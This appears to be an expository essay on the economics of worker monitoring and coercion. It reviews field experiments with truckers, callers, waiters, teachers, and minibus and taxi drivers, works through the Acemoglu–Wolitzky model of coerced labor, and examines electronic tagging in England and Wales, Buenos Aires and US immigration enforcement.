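Companies chose which trucks to equip with computers, so the firms that bought them may have been changing in other ways as well. Baker and Hubbard, in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, partly deal with this by comparing the effects of different computer features between 1987 and 1997. Features that helped a company control its drivers led shippers to carry more goods in their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers decide where to send a truck led shippers to hire outside carriers instead. A general tendency for growing or modernizing firms to buy computers wouldn't explain these opposite effects.

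Contracts changed considerably. Drivers who might have run their own businesses became employees, and companies could write speed limits into employment contracts because they now had records to enforce them. Drivers who didn't own their trucks also drove better if the truck had a computer. The effect on drivers' incomes is less clear, because a driver who gives up his truck loses the profits but no longer pays for fuel.

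The recorders also weaken one of Shapiro and Stiglitz's objections to bonds. A log of the truck's speed can help a company prove that a driver broke the rules, or help a driver who followed them defend himself. Better records can therefore make fines and bonuses workable in jobs where dismissal used to be the only credible punishment.

### Callers, waiters and teachers

In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested the "rational cheater" model, in which people misbehave whenever the gain exceeds the expected punishment. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the experiment involved 768 employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned potential donors to a nonprofit. A caller could claim a pledge that the donor had never made. The company varied how much it checked on employees as they did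 their normal jobs.

A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when they were checked less, roughly as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't react. Innovation Growth Lab, a research organization, reports that the callers who took advantage tended to be those who thought the employer unfair or uncaring. It reports a 78 percent difference between the two groups' responses, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. Callers' opinions of the company weren't randomly assigned, so unfair treatment may have caused the cheating, or dishonest people may think worse of their employers. Either way, a firm that assumes everyone is a rational cheater will pay to watch many people who would have behaved anyway.

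In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee followed 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell by about a fifth. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, which was worth far more than the stolen money, and most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently. The owners didn't change the terms of employment. Waiters lost what they had been stealing but could earn more in tips because they were selling more. The revenue gain is surprisingly large for software that only looks for theft, and restaurants may have made other improvements around the same time.

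Cameras had a large effect on effort in a 2012 experiment by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan in rural India, but the employer also changed the pay. In about half of 113 single-teacher schools, a student photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month, plus 50 for each day they attended beyond the tenth, while the others earned a flat 1,000. Teachers were absent 21 percent of the time in the camera schools and 42 percent in the rest, and children's test scores improved in the camera schools.

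A teacher in the camera group had to come in for 20 days a month to earn what the others got automatically. Teachers who attended regularly could earn more than before, and those who were often absent earned less. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan used variation in attendance within the month to separate the effect of the pay from that of the monitoring, and concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money. Here the camera mattered mainly because it let the employer pay for attendance.

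Performance pay can create more misbehavior to monitor. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports another experiment with callers seeking donations, covering over 6,500 calls by more than 80 workers. Paying workers by their rank among coworkers raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage.

### Does control put people off?

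Monitoring could make honest people, such as the callers who didn't cheat, work less. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Falk and Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points and let him pass some of them to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose how many to pass, the principal could require a small minimum. A purely selfish agent would pass only the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal facing such an agent should always get more points by requiring it.

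Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the principal could require at least 10 points, agents gave about 23 without the requirement and about 17.5 with it, so imposing it left the principal worse off on average. Many agents seem to have taken the requirement as a sign of distrust.

This is good evidence that control can backfire, but the result depends on conditions that many workplaces lack. The minimum was low, and agents who felt trusted gave more than twice that amount. A minimum also doesn't measure effort above it. The Indian teachers were absent on 42 percent of days without cameras, so their employer had much less goodwill to lose. The experiment also measured a single choice between strangers, whereas a worker who proves himself reliable may gain his boss's trust over several months, as seems to have happened with some minibus drivers in Kenya.

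### Minibuses in Nairobi

The owner of a matatu, one of Nairobi's private minibuses, usually sets the driver a daily target, which was about $31 at the start of the experiment in *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021). The driver hands over that amount and keeps the rest of the fares, while the owner pays for repairs. The driver therefore has good reason to take a bumpy road off his licensed route to avoid traffic and collect more fares, even if it breaks the shock absorbers. The owner can't see how many passengers boarded, so when a driver brings back too little money, the owner can't tell whether he was unlucky, lazy or dishonest.

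Kelley and her coauthors fitted 255 minibuses with trackers that recorded location, hours, distance and unsafe driving. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to the data through a phone app for six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the trackers, so the experiment measured the effect of giving owners access to the data.

Owners changed the contract only a little, keeping the target system but lowering the target by about 5 percent, according to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the published results, *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). In the 2021 version of the study, the estimated drop was too imprecise to rule out chance. A lower target gives the driver less reason to take risks. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer conclude in the published paper, *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), that owners changed the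 terms to get more effort and less risk.

Drivers changed their behavior much more. By the sixth month, those whose owners had the data were working almost an hour and a half longer each day, though 14-hour days were already normal. They also stayed closer to their licensed routes. Repair costs fell by roughly 45 percent, and profits were almost 14 percent higher by the fourth month. The device cost $125, which an owner could recover in less than three months.

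The drivers collected about the same fares as before but had to work longer. In the 2021 figures, a driver's own daily take rose by about 23 cents from around $9.60, while his hours rose by about 10 percent, so he earned roughly 7 percent less per hour. Kelley and colleagues used a model of the contract to value the extra hours and the changes in driving. They estimated that the arrangement became worth $31 less to the driver, out of $442, and $41 more to the owner. The combined gain was only $10, and it would have been negative if the job had become more than 25 percent more burdensome for drivers. Their estimate was 22 percent. Most of the owner's gain was therefore the driver's loss, as we would expect from the theory of employment rents.

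Yet 98 percent of the drivers said they preferred having the device. Schönholzer attributes this to better relations with the owners, who had been so suspicious that honest drivers couldn't convince them they had done their jobs. That is probably part of the reason, but in a text-message survey with a 60 percent response rate, nearly three quarters of respondents reported no change in the relationship and one quarter reported an improvement. Some drivers may have liked the tracker for other reasons, and some may have been polite to the researchers. Only 3 percent reported a worse relationship, so there is little sign here of the resentment that Falk and Kosfeld found.

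A later experiment suggests that drivers' habits don't change permanently. In *Safer Driving for a Price*, Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley tested an incentive scheme for safe driving on 203 Kenyan minibuses. Drivers reduced speeding by 29 percent and harsh braking by 13 percent, with little effect on their hours or earnings, but the improvement faded quickly.

### Taxi drivers who refused

The Kenyan drivers had little say in whether the owner could watch them. *Asymmetric Information and Digital Technology Adoption* (Houeix, 2026) studies taxi drivers in Senegal who did have a say. Houeix worked with a mobile money company to offer drivers in Dakar a way to take payment by phone. Drivers wanted it because they often lost money or customers for lack of small change. The payment system also produced a list of transactions, which the company could show to the car's owner or keep from him.

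Dakar's taxi drivers pay the car's owner a fixed weekly rent, usually about $100, and keep the rest of what they earn. Some also receive an upfront monthly payment from the owner. Among 608 pairs of owners and drivers who were willing to use the system, Houeix randomly varied what the owner could see. Some owners saw every transaction, some saw only a total up to a limit, and some saw nothing. A control group didn't get the system.

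To measure effort without relying on what drivers said, he had surveyors hail 7,896 taxis and note their license plates. Taxis whose owners could see every transaction turned up 38 percent more often than those in the control group. Effort didn't clearly rise when owners saw only totals, although the drivers knew the owner was getting some information. Owners apparently needed times and dates to judge how hard someone was working. Even the full list of transactions was a rough guide, because only about 13 percent of a driver's revenue came through the phone.

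Owners who saw all the data became 12 percentage points more likely to make the upfront payment, and the rent stayed the same. Drivers' average monthly income rose, though this doesn't account for their extra work. Drivers were also a third less likely to have parted from the owner after nine months, which suggests that owners weren't mainly using the data to find people to fire. Houeix argues that the data helped owners tell bad luck from low effort. Owners' profits rose by an estimated 6 percent, but this could easily be chance.

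These results don't fit the simplest version of the no-shirking wage, in which better detection lowers pay and doesn't change effort. In Dakar, as in Nairobi, effort changed most. The Dakar owners shared some of the gain with drivers, probably because a driver who had to work harder without a share of it would have left or gone back to shirking. However, all these drivers had agreed to join a system that might reveal their behavior to the owner.

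Half of the drivers Houeix first approached refused to give the company the owner's phone number, which they had to do to sign up. They were poorer than those who signed up, carried 11 percent fewer passengers and were less likely to have finished primary school. He went back to 433 of them and offered the same system again, telling a randomly chosen group that the owner wouldn't see their transactions. That promise nearly doubled the share who signed up. The technology cost the same in both offers, so many of these drivers were clearly refusing because of the monitoring.

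Houeix then used a model based on both experiments to estimate what would happen if drivers couldn't refuse the system. Requiring every driver to use it while owners could see the data would lower the welfare of less able drivers by 8 percent, and owners and drivers together would gain slightly less than if adoption stayed voluntary. Their combined gain would be largest if the system hid the data from owners, because many more drivers would use it. The payment company later made hiding the data the default in Senegal's taxi market.

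## Why cheaper force leads to more force: the Acemoglu and Wolitzky model

The Dakar taxi drivers who disliked being watched could turn down the payment system and carry on as before. A coerced worker can also refuse, but his employer has made sure that refusing will hurt him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model how much of this harm an employer will pay for, and what happens to the worker when its price falls. If the price halves, the employer in their model buys more threats rather than keeping the same ones and saving the money.

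### Wages, punishments and guns

The model has one employer and one worker, say a miner who either fills his quota or misses it. If he fills it, the employer sells an amount x of ore at price P and receives Px; otherwise the employer gets nothing. The miner's effort, a, is his chance of filling the quota. The burden of this effort on him, c(a), rises more and more steeply as a approaches 1. The employer can see whether the miner filled the quota but not how hard he tried.

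The employer moves first, buying an amount of "guns", g, and offering a contract with a wage w for success and a punishment p for failure. The guns cost him ηχ(g). χ gets steeper as g rises, so each additional unit costs more than the last, and a lower η makes any amount of guns cheaper. The miner then accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he gets ū − g, because each unit of guns does him one unit of harm.

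A miner who accepts is better off by w + p if he succeeds, because he gets the wage and avoids the punishment. He tries harder until a little more effort costs him as much as it is worth:

c′(a) = w + p.

He accepts only if the contract is at least as good as refusing, and the employer has no reason to offer more than that, so

aw − (1 − a)p − c(a) = ū − g.

The left side is the miner's average pay, minus his average punishment, minus the cost of his effort. Solving the two equations for the wage gives

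w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g.

For a given level of effort, one more unit of guns therefore lets the employer cut the wage by one unit. He pays the wage only when the miner succeeds, though, so on average he saves a. The extra unit costs him ηχ′(g), and he stops buying when the cost equals the saving:

χ′(g) = a/η.

If η falls, the right side rises and the employer buys more guns, even at the same level of effort. Effort rises too, because effort and coercion are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. A unit of guns saves the employer 0.5 on average if the miner succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if he succeeds nine times in ten. Guns also make effort more valuable, since an employer who pays less for each success wants more successes.

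### A worked example

Suppose that c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a, χ(g) = g²/2, Px = 2.2 and ū = 0.2. These are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions. Here χ′(g) = g, so the employer buys g = a/η. His profit is

2a + a ln(1 − a) + ag − ηg²/2,

which is highest when

2 + ln(1 − a) − a/(1 − a) + a/η = 0.

The table gives the solution for three values of η. An infinite η means the employer can't buy guns at any price, for example because the law effectively prevents it.

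| | η infinite | η = 2 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (chance of success) | 0.547 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Guns | 0 | 0.293 | 0.622 |
| Wage after success | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Punishment after failure | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Spending on guns | 0 | 0.086 | 0.194 |
| Employer's profit | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Miner's welfare | 0.20 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Profit plus welfare | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

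When η falls from 2 to 1, guns more than double, because the price halves and the miner works harder. Spending on guns rises from 0.086 to 0.194. The increase in guns is a general result, but whether spending rises depends on χ. If harm beyond a certain point were almost impossible to inflict at any price, the employer would get slightly more guns for less money. An employer who spends less on force may therefore be coercing his workers more.

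Between the first and last columns, the miner loses 0.62 and the employer gains only 0.17. Guns account for 0.19 of the difference. The miner's average punishment, its severity times his chance of failing, rises from 0.10 to 0.41. The extra ore, net of the miner's extra effort, is worth only 0.06. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. A unit of guns takes a full unit from the miner, while the employer saves only *a* and has to pay for the guns.

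Every employer in this version uses some force, because the first small amount of harm costs almost nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a fixed cost, such as the price of a slave or the risk of breaking the law. In the example, force adds 0.08 to profit when η is 2 and 0.17 when it is 1. If the fixed cost were 0.1, an employer would use no force when η is 2 and the full 0.622 when it is 1. As with the break-even rule, a modest fall in the price of force can lead an employer to switch from hiring without force to coercing workers.

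### Hard work is not efficiency

Effort is efficient when a little more would cost the miner as much as the extra ore is worth, so c′(a) = Px. In the example the efficient level is 0.6875, and effort is below it in all three columns. Cheaper force therefore raises output by more than it raises the cost of effort, at least at first.

If η falls below about 0.50, effort passes the efficient level. By then the wage has dropped to zero and the miner works only to avoid punishment. The rule g = a/η no longer applies, because there is no wage left to cut. More guns help only by making the miner accept a contract with a harsher punishment, which makes him work harder still. At an η of 0.25, effort is about 0.80. Output minus the cost of effort is back to 0.96, the same as with no guns, and the miner's welfare is −1.59.

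This matters for an old dispute about American slavery. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reported in 1974 that slaves in the South were highly productive, and argued that slavery may have been economically efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree that coercion makes people work harder, but in their model welfare can still fall a lot.

Well-paid workers aren't necessarily well treated, either. Suppose η is 1 and the ore is worth 2.6 instead of 2.2. The wage after success rises from 0.55 to 0.63, but the employer also buys more guns, and the miner's welfare falls from −0.42 to −0.46. In this model, a coerced worker is always better off with a less productive employer, whereas free workers usually gain from a more productive one. Trade in slaves therefore makes the slaves worse off, because the most productive employers will pay the most for them.

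Coerced workers also have a reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to their current employer, and even to sabotage his equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another reason why slavery is less common in work that needs care, in addition to the limits of pain that Fenoaltea described. If careful work also takes skill, workers may choose not to acquire it.

### What better monitoring changes

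A lower η makes it cheaper to hurt a miner who refuses the job, but it doesn't help the employer see how hard the miner works. Suppose η stays at 2 and the employer installs equipment that shows him exactly how much effort the miner puts in. The employer can now demand a particular level of effort and punish anything less. He will demand the efficient level, 0.6875, because he keeps whatever is left after compensating the miner.

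He will also buy more guns. When effort was hidden, a threat saved him money only if the miner succeeded. Now he pays for the effort itself, whether or not it produces ore, so each unit of guns saves a full unit of pay. The condition becomes

χ′(g) = 1/η.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the profit formula behind this condition to show how much their results depend on hidden effort. The figures for the miner are calculated from that formula. When η is 2, guns rise from 0.293 to 0.5 although the price of force hasn't changed, and spending on them nearly triples, from 0.086 to 0.25. The miner's average pay falls from 0.46 to 0.18, and his welfare falls from −0.09 to −0.30. The employer's profit rises from 0.74 to 1.09.

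If his employer had no guns, the miner would lose nothing from the same equipment, because he would get his outside option of 0.2 with or without it. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, better monitoring hurts free workers by reducing their employment rent. The miner has no rent to lose, because the threat of punishment already lets the employer hold him to what he would get by refusing. Monitoring hurts him only by making it more profitable for the employer to worsen that alternative.

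Cheaper force and better monitoring also have opposite effects on how much violence an outsider would see. While effort is hidden, the employer punishes every miner who fails, including those who worked hard and were unlucky. At an η of 2, the employer punishes 41 percent of the time. If force becomes cheaper, failures become a little rarer, but the punishment for each rises from 0.62 to 1.10. Under perfect monitoring, the employer punishes only disobedience and the miner obeys, so nobody would observe any punishment, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out. A historian who counted floggings or fines might conclude that such a mine had become milder, even though the threat against anyone who refused to work there had grown by 70 percent.

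Once the employer can dictate effort, a lower η makes the miner poorer but no longer makes him work harder, as long as he still receives some pay. The amount of coercion also stops depending on the price of ore or the miner's outside option. These results assume perfect monitoring. A camera that shows the employer a little more than before would probably have effects between these and the results when he can't dictate effort.

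### Chwe's model of pain

Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, modeled an employer who can inflict pain for poor results but can't change what the worker would get by leaving. A worker accepts such a contract only if it is at least as good as his alternatives, so the workers who get hurt are those with bad alternatives. Chwe uses this to explain why employers during the industrial revolution beat child laborers but not adults.

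The first column of the table resembles Chwe's case. The employer has no guns, yet the contract includes a punishment of 0.22 for failure. The miner accepts because the wage makes up for it on average, leaving him with the same 0.2 that he would get by leaving. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, coercion usually increases efficiency in Chwe's model but reduces total welfare in theirs. They note that Chwe wrote that forcing someone to work means changing what that person gets by refusing, and then assumed that the employer couldn't change that. His assumption suits a worker who is free to leave, but if the employer has taken the worker's passport, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's assumption is more suitable.

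People with worse alternatives suffer more in both models. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer uses less force on workers with good alternatives, even though they have more reason to leave. These workers are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, pays out on success less often and saves less by having guns. If the miner's outside option rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when η is 1, guns fall from 0.622 to 0.555, and his welfare rises by 0.57, more than the 0.5 increase in the outside option. Labor scarcity can increase or reduce coercion, since it tends to raise both the price of what workers produce and what they could earn elsewhere.

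### How realistic are the assumptions?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers don't compete for workers, so an employer makes a decent offer only to stop the worker from running away. They defend this assumption by pointing to serfs tied to the land and to modern workers whom employers lure to a remote plantation or mine and then forbid to leave.

Elsewhere employers did compete for workers, and it took laws to stop them. After the Civil War, Southern states fined employers for "enticement", which meant making an offer to a worker already under contract. Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated that raising the fine by $13, or 10 percent, made black sharecroppers 12 percent less likely to move. It also lowered daily wages by about a cent and reduced how much black workers' pay grew with experience. The effect on wages is small, but it suggests that planters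 would have bid for each other's workers without the fines.

The United Arab Emirates relaxed a similar restriction in 2011. Once a migrant's contract expired, a new employer could renew his visa without the old employer's written permission. In an abstract quoted on Chris Blattman's blog, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang report that migrants already in the country earned more after the reform, while new migrants earned less because firms wanted fewer of them. In the model's terms, a rival's offer improves a worker's outside option, and a rule against such offers removes that improvement. The assumption of no competition therefore fits best where laws or isolation already prevent employers from competing.

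The model also assumes that carrying out a punishment costs the employer nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that their results still hold if punishment costs money, provided each additional unit costs no more than the last. That may be true of flogging up to a point, but it is less likely where a harsher punishment leaves the worker unable to work. If costs rise steeply enough, higher effort may no longer make guns more valuable, because cutting the wage requires harsher punishments. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also allow for a miner who runs away after failing, before the employer can punish him. Cheaper force still never reduces coercion or effort, as long as the employer can't hurt him more at that stage than at the start.

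Employers in the model always pay what they promise. This assumption is questionable because a mine owner with armed guards can refuse to pay, and a miner who expects this won't work harder for the promised wage. If one more unit of guns reduces the wage the miner expects by more than one unit, the job becomes harder to fill, even though refusing it has become more dangerous. Cheaper force could then lead to less effort.

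Finally, each employer in the main model buys his own guns, but employers still affect each other because a runaway may end up with another coercive employer. If half of all runaways do, each unit of guns that the average employer buys lowers every worker's outside option by a full unit, which encourages other employers to coerce more. Higher output lowers the price of ore, which discourages coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that cheaper force still raises total output and average coercion. If there are several equilibria, they prove this for the highest and the lowest.

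Employers have often coerced jointly, through police and courts that the public may pay for. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that their results extend to joint coercion, but they leave open how employers get the state's help. Each employer would rather the others paid for the guards, so a group that can't make its members contribute will coerce less than one that can.

British courts provide a partial test of the model. Until 1875, employers could have workers criminally prosecuted for breaking their contracts. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, found that prosecutions rose when higher output prices increased the demand for labor in the textile, iron and coal industries. This fits the prediction that a higher P leads to more coercion. Abolishing the criminal penalties was like raising η, and afterwards wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions.

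Both findings are in the direction the model predicts, but neither measures effort, so they can't show whether cheaper coercion made people work harder. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of g, since a threat that keeps every worker in his job leads to no prosecutions. Naidu and Yuchtman explain their results with a different model, in which some workers break their contracts. The evidence therefore supports the general idea that employers use more force when it is more profitable, but it doesn't favor Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation over others.

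## Fewer guards or more people under control

When force gets cheaper in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers buy more of it. Prisons and immigration agencies face a similar choice when a device lets fewer staff keep track of the same number of people. They can keep the number under control the same and save on staff, or they can expand control by adding people or watching the same people more closely, which is the scale effect. Electronic tagging is a useful test because it performs some of a prison's functions at a fraction of the price. An ankle device reports whether the wearer is at home, where he goes or, in some versions, whether he has been drinking.

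### When cheaper control costs more

Total spending S is the number of people under control, N, times the average cost of controlling each one, c:

S = N × c.

If the cost per person falls from c₀ to c₁ while the number rises from N₀ to N₁, spending rises when

N₁/N₀ > c₀/c₁.

If the cost of controlling each person falls to a fifth, for example, total spending rises only if the number of people under control grows more than fivefold. The same rule applies to total guard labor if c is guard hours per person.

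Suppose a government holds 1,000 people in prison at 100 a day each, and a tag costs 20 a day. (These figures are invented.)

| Case | In prison | Tagged | Under control | Daily spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tags | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Tags only, number triples | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Tags only, number grows sixfold | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 tags, half replace prison | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 70,000 |
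| 1,000 tags, none replace prison | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 120,000 |

The last two rows are more realistic, since governments that buy tags also keep their prisons. A tag saves 80 a day if the wearer would otherwise be in prison and costs an extra 20 if he would otherwise be free, so the government saves money as long as more than one wearer in five would have been in prison. A fall in spending therefore doesn't show that tags mainly replace prison, because the government would spend less than before even if 700 of 1,000 wearers would otherwise have been free.

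Criminologists call the addition of people who would otherwise have been free, or under lighter supervision, "net-widening".

### What a tag costs and what it replaces

In England and Wales, tagging costs about £4,900 per person a year, or £13.40 a day, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026). This includes costs to the probation service but not to the police or courts. Comparisons with custody are older. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013), in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, cite a 2006 report by the same office that put tagging at about 20 percent of the cost of custody. They also report that in Washington State a tag cost $5.75 a day and a place in jail about $61. At those prices, tagging would save money even if only one wearer in ten would otherwise have been in jail, but in practice the share would have to be higher, at least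 at first, because a jail with a few empty beds needs almost as many guards as a full one.

Costs for American immigration enforcement are less certain. Data published by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in May 2023 showed its contractor charging $550,000 a day, or about $2.30 for each of the 235,890 people in the data. But TRAC's *ICE Again Bungles Alternatives to Detention Data* (2023) calls the release inaccurate, because it showed the number of people on ankle monitors growing forty-one-fold within a month. An estimate cited by Di Tella and Schargrodsky put the operating cost of an American prison at $62 per prisoner per day, though immigration detention may cost more or less.

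An electronic tag replaces the guard who checks that a prisoner is still there, but it can't stop him from leaving, and somebody still has to bring him back. In England and Wales, the company Serco fits the tags and runs a monitoring center day and night. A government review that the National Audit Office cites found between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, or very roughly 20 to 100 per wearer. Staff must look at every alert, although software errors cause 3 to 10 percent of them and only 10 to 50 percent lead to a breach report. Serco's contract allows it 29 to 53 hours after a breach to send officials the details, whereas a prison guard would probably notice an empty cell the same day.

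Tags can also save police work. Since 2021 some burglars and thieves have had to wear location tags after leaving prison, and police can compare their movements with the times and places of new crimes. Ruling out suspects this way avoided an estimated 16,000 arrests.

The two effects push Serco's staffing in opposite directions. The company planned to send one officer instead of two on more of its visits, which would have almost halved its field workforce, but delays in moving to new systems held this up. Meanwhile, the government decided to tag many more people and has agreed to pay Serco up to £6 million to keep staff for the busiest periods.

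### Did tags replace prison in England and Wales?

The number of people with tags rose from about 13,400 in January 2021 to 28,700 in March 2026, although the definition changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* gives 27,496 for 30 September 2026. Some of the recent fall is due to better record-keeping, since officials closed expired orders in June, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders*. The March total overstates actual control because it still included some people whose devices had been disconnected for two weeks or more. Officials were also reviewing a further 8,900 cases in which somebody had an active order but no tag.

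Whether a tag replaced a prison cell depends on who is wearing it. On 30 September, 9,060 wearers were on bail awaiting a court hearing. Until March 2026, courts could tag people on bail only to avoid sending them to jail, so in principle each of these tags replaced a cell. Judges might still have tagged people they would otherwise have released, since nobody could check what they would have done. The Sentencing Act 2026 removed the restriction, so courts can now tag people who would have been free on bail anyway. The ministry expected about 8,000 more bail cases with tags each year, partly because of this change and partly because of a growing court backlog. The number of people on bail with tags has instead fallen by about 600 since March, nearly all of it in the month of the record clean-up. Six months is too short to tell whether the wider power will have the expected effect.

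Another 10,290 wearers had left prison. Some had gone home early on condition that they wore a tag and kept a curfew, so the tag replaced part of their time in prison. The burglars and thieves with location tags were generally due for release anyway, as were the domestic abusers whom officials began to tag in some areas in 2023, so for them the tag was an additional control.

Current policy uses tags both to replace time in prison and to monitor more people after release. From September 2026, many prisoners can leave after a third of their sentence instead of 40 or 50 percent, and must then wear a tag until the 40 percent point. Someone serving six years would leave after 24 months and wear a tag for about five months that he would previously have spent in prison. The ministry has also announced that it will normally tag all prison leavers, including people who would previously have left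 without a tag.

Alcohol tags, which 5,188 people were wearing in September, are closer to a pure expansion of control. A court can ban an offender from drinking for up to 120 days, and the tag checks for alcohol continuously, which a probation officer could hardly do by visiting.

People can even end up back in prison because tags reveal breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. The ministry expects the police to handle about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody, although some will result from the wider use of bail rather than from tags.

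Adding a tag may still benefit other people. In evaluations published in 2025, curfew tags were associated with reoffending rates about 8 percentage points lower among people with suspended sentences and 11 points lower among those with community orders. The differences were smaller when measured by court convictions, and it is unclear whether the benefit lasts after the tag comes off.

The evidence of net-widening in the United States is also mostly about who gets a tag. Di Tella and Schargrodsky write that American courts and agencies often tag former prisoners who would otherwise have had lighter supervision. They cite a study of tagged violent offenders in Georgia who would otherwise have been released without a tag. These offenders reoffended about as often as an untagged group. The tags may have prevented some crime if officials picked the more dangerous people for tagging, but they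 didn't replace prison.

### Buenos Aires, where tags did replace prison

Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied a tagging program in the Province of Buenos Aires, where prisoners often waited years for a trial in overcrowded prisons that lacked food and sanitation. From late 1997, judges could let some of them wait at home with an ankle bracelet instead. The province had only 300 bracelets, which it gave out first come, first served, and the office in charge had fewer than 20 employees.

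Comparing tagged people with prisoners is usually misleading because judges may tag those they think least likely to reoffend. In Buenos Aires, however, each case went to whichever judge was on duty on the day of the arrest, and a lottery decided the duty periods. Two thirds of the judges never used tags, while some regarded long imprisonment before trial as a violation of human rights. An accused robber's chance of getting a tag therefore depended partly on the lottery.

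Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared 386 men who had worn tags with 1,140 former prisoners of similar age, alleged crime, criminal history and time in detention. Over an average of nearly three years after release, 13.2 percent of the tagged men went back to prison for a new crime, compared with 22.4 percent of the others. They then used how willing each judge generally was to use tags to isolate the part of the difference due to luck. They estimated that tagging instead of imprisonment reduced reoffending by 11 to 16 percentage points, or at least half the prisoners' rate on most of their estimates.

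This is strong evidence because the differences between judges were close to a random experiment. It is less clear why tagging worked. Among the tagged men, those who had spent a larger share of their detention at home reoffended less (9.8 percent against 16.6 percent), which suggests that prison itself made people more likely to reoffend. But once other characteristics are accounted for, that difference could be due to chance. The benefit of tagging may be smaller in countries where prisons are less brutal.

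The tag was milder than prison and also cheaper, at about $10 a day compared with $34. Over an average detention of 660 days, the province saved $15,840 per person. Di Tella and Schargrodsky added $8,056 for the reduction in later crime and subtracted $5,436 for crimes by people who escaped, for a total gain of $18,460. This rough calculation leaves out the possibility that milder punishment would deter fewer people from crime in the first place.

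Escape was the main weakness. About 17 percent of the tagged men broke their bracelets and fled, while the prisoners in the sample had no recorded escapes. In 2008 a man who had escaped from the program killed a family of four. He had earlier been convicted of a triple murder but had been tagged on a handgun charge. The province suspended the program that October, although tags were still cheaper than prison and the average wearer was less likely to reoffend.

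Only 300 people could wear a tag at once, so this program could not have shown a large-scale effect. Di Tella and Schargrodsky note that a cheaper, more humane punishment might lead a society to put more people under supervision overall.

### Why growth doesn't prove the scale effect

American immigration enforcement may be an example of the scale effect. ICE's Alternatives to Detention program tracks people awaiting decisions in their deportation cases through ankle monitors, a phone app or telephone calls. The program grew from 117,682 people in September 2021, according to figures relayed by LexisNexis (2021), to about 375,000 by late 2022, according to Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*. Most of them used the app, SmartLINK, which asks people to send selfies. The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to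 Electronic Monitoring* put app users at 255,602 out of 316,700. An app is probably cheaper than an ankle monitor that somebody has to fit and collect, so falling costs may have made this growth possible.

But enrollment dropped to about 242,000 by early May 2023 and has been roughly flat since that July. The app's price is unlikely to have risen enough in a few months to explain most of the fall. Biometric Update reported that in 2025 the contractor expected it might be monitoring 450,000 people or more by 2026. The actual number in April 2026 was 180,701, according to TRAC, a data center at Syracuse University.

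We also can't tell from these totals whether monitoring replaces detention. TRAC's *ICE Immigration Detention* (2026) gives 68,289 people in detention and 179,991 in the monitoring program in early February. By April, detention had fallen by nearly 8,000, to 60,311, while monitoring had grown by only 710. Perhaps few of the people who left detention entered the program, or perhaps others left the program as they joined. Some may have been deported.

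ICE controlled people in its monitoring program more closely even though their number hardly changed. In June 2025, an ICE memo told staff to put ankle monitors on everyone in the program "whenever possible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025). Sanchez (2025), in *ICE increasing use of ankle monitors for non-detained migrants, new data shows*, counted 29,089 people with monitors that September, and Medill on the Hill reports that the number nearly doubled in the months after the memo. Morrissey's *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up for Immigration* (2025) found that ICE was also fitting them to people who had come to their court hearings, so at least some of the new wearers were already complying. The Amica Center, which advocates for immigrants, argues that such monitoring is another form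 of detention rather than an alternative to it. This was a scale effect in the sense that the same people came under closer control, but the immediate cause was an order from ICE rather than a cheaper device.

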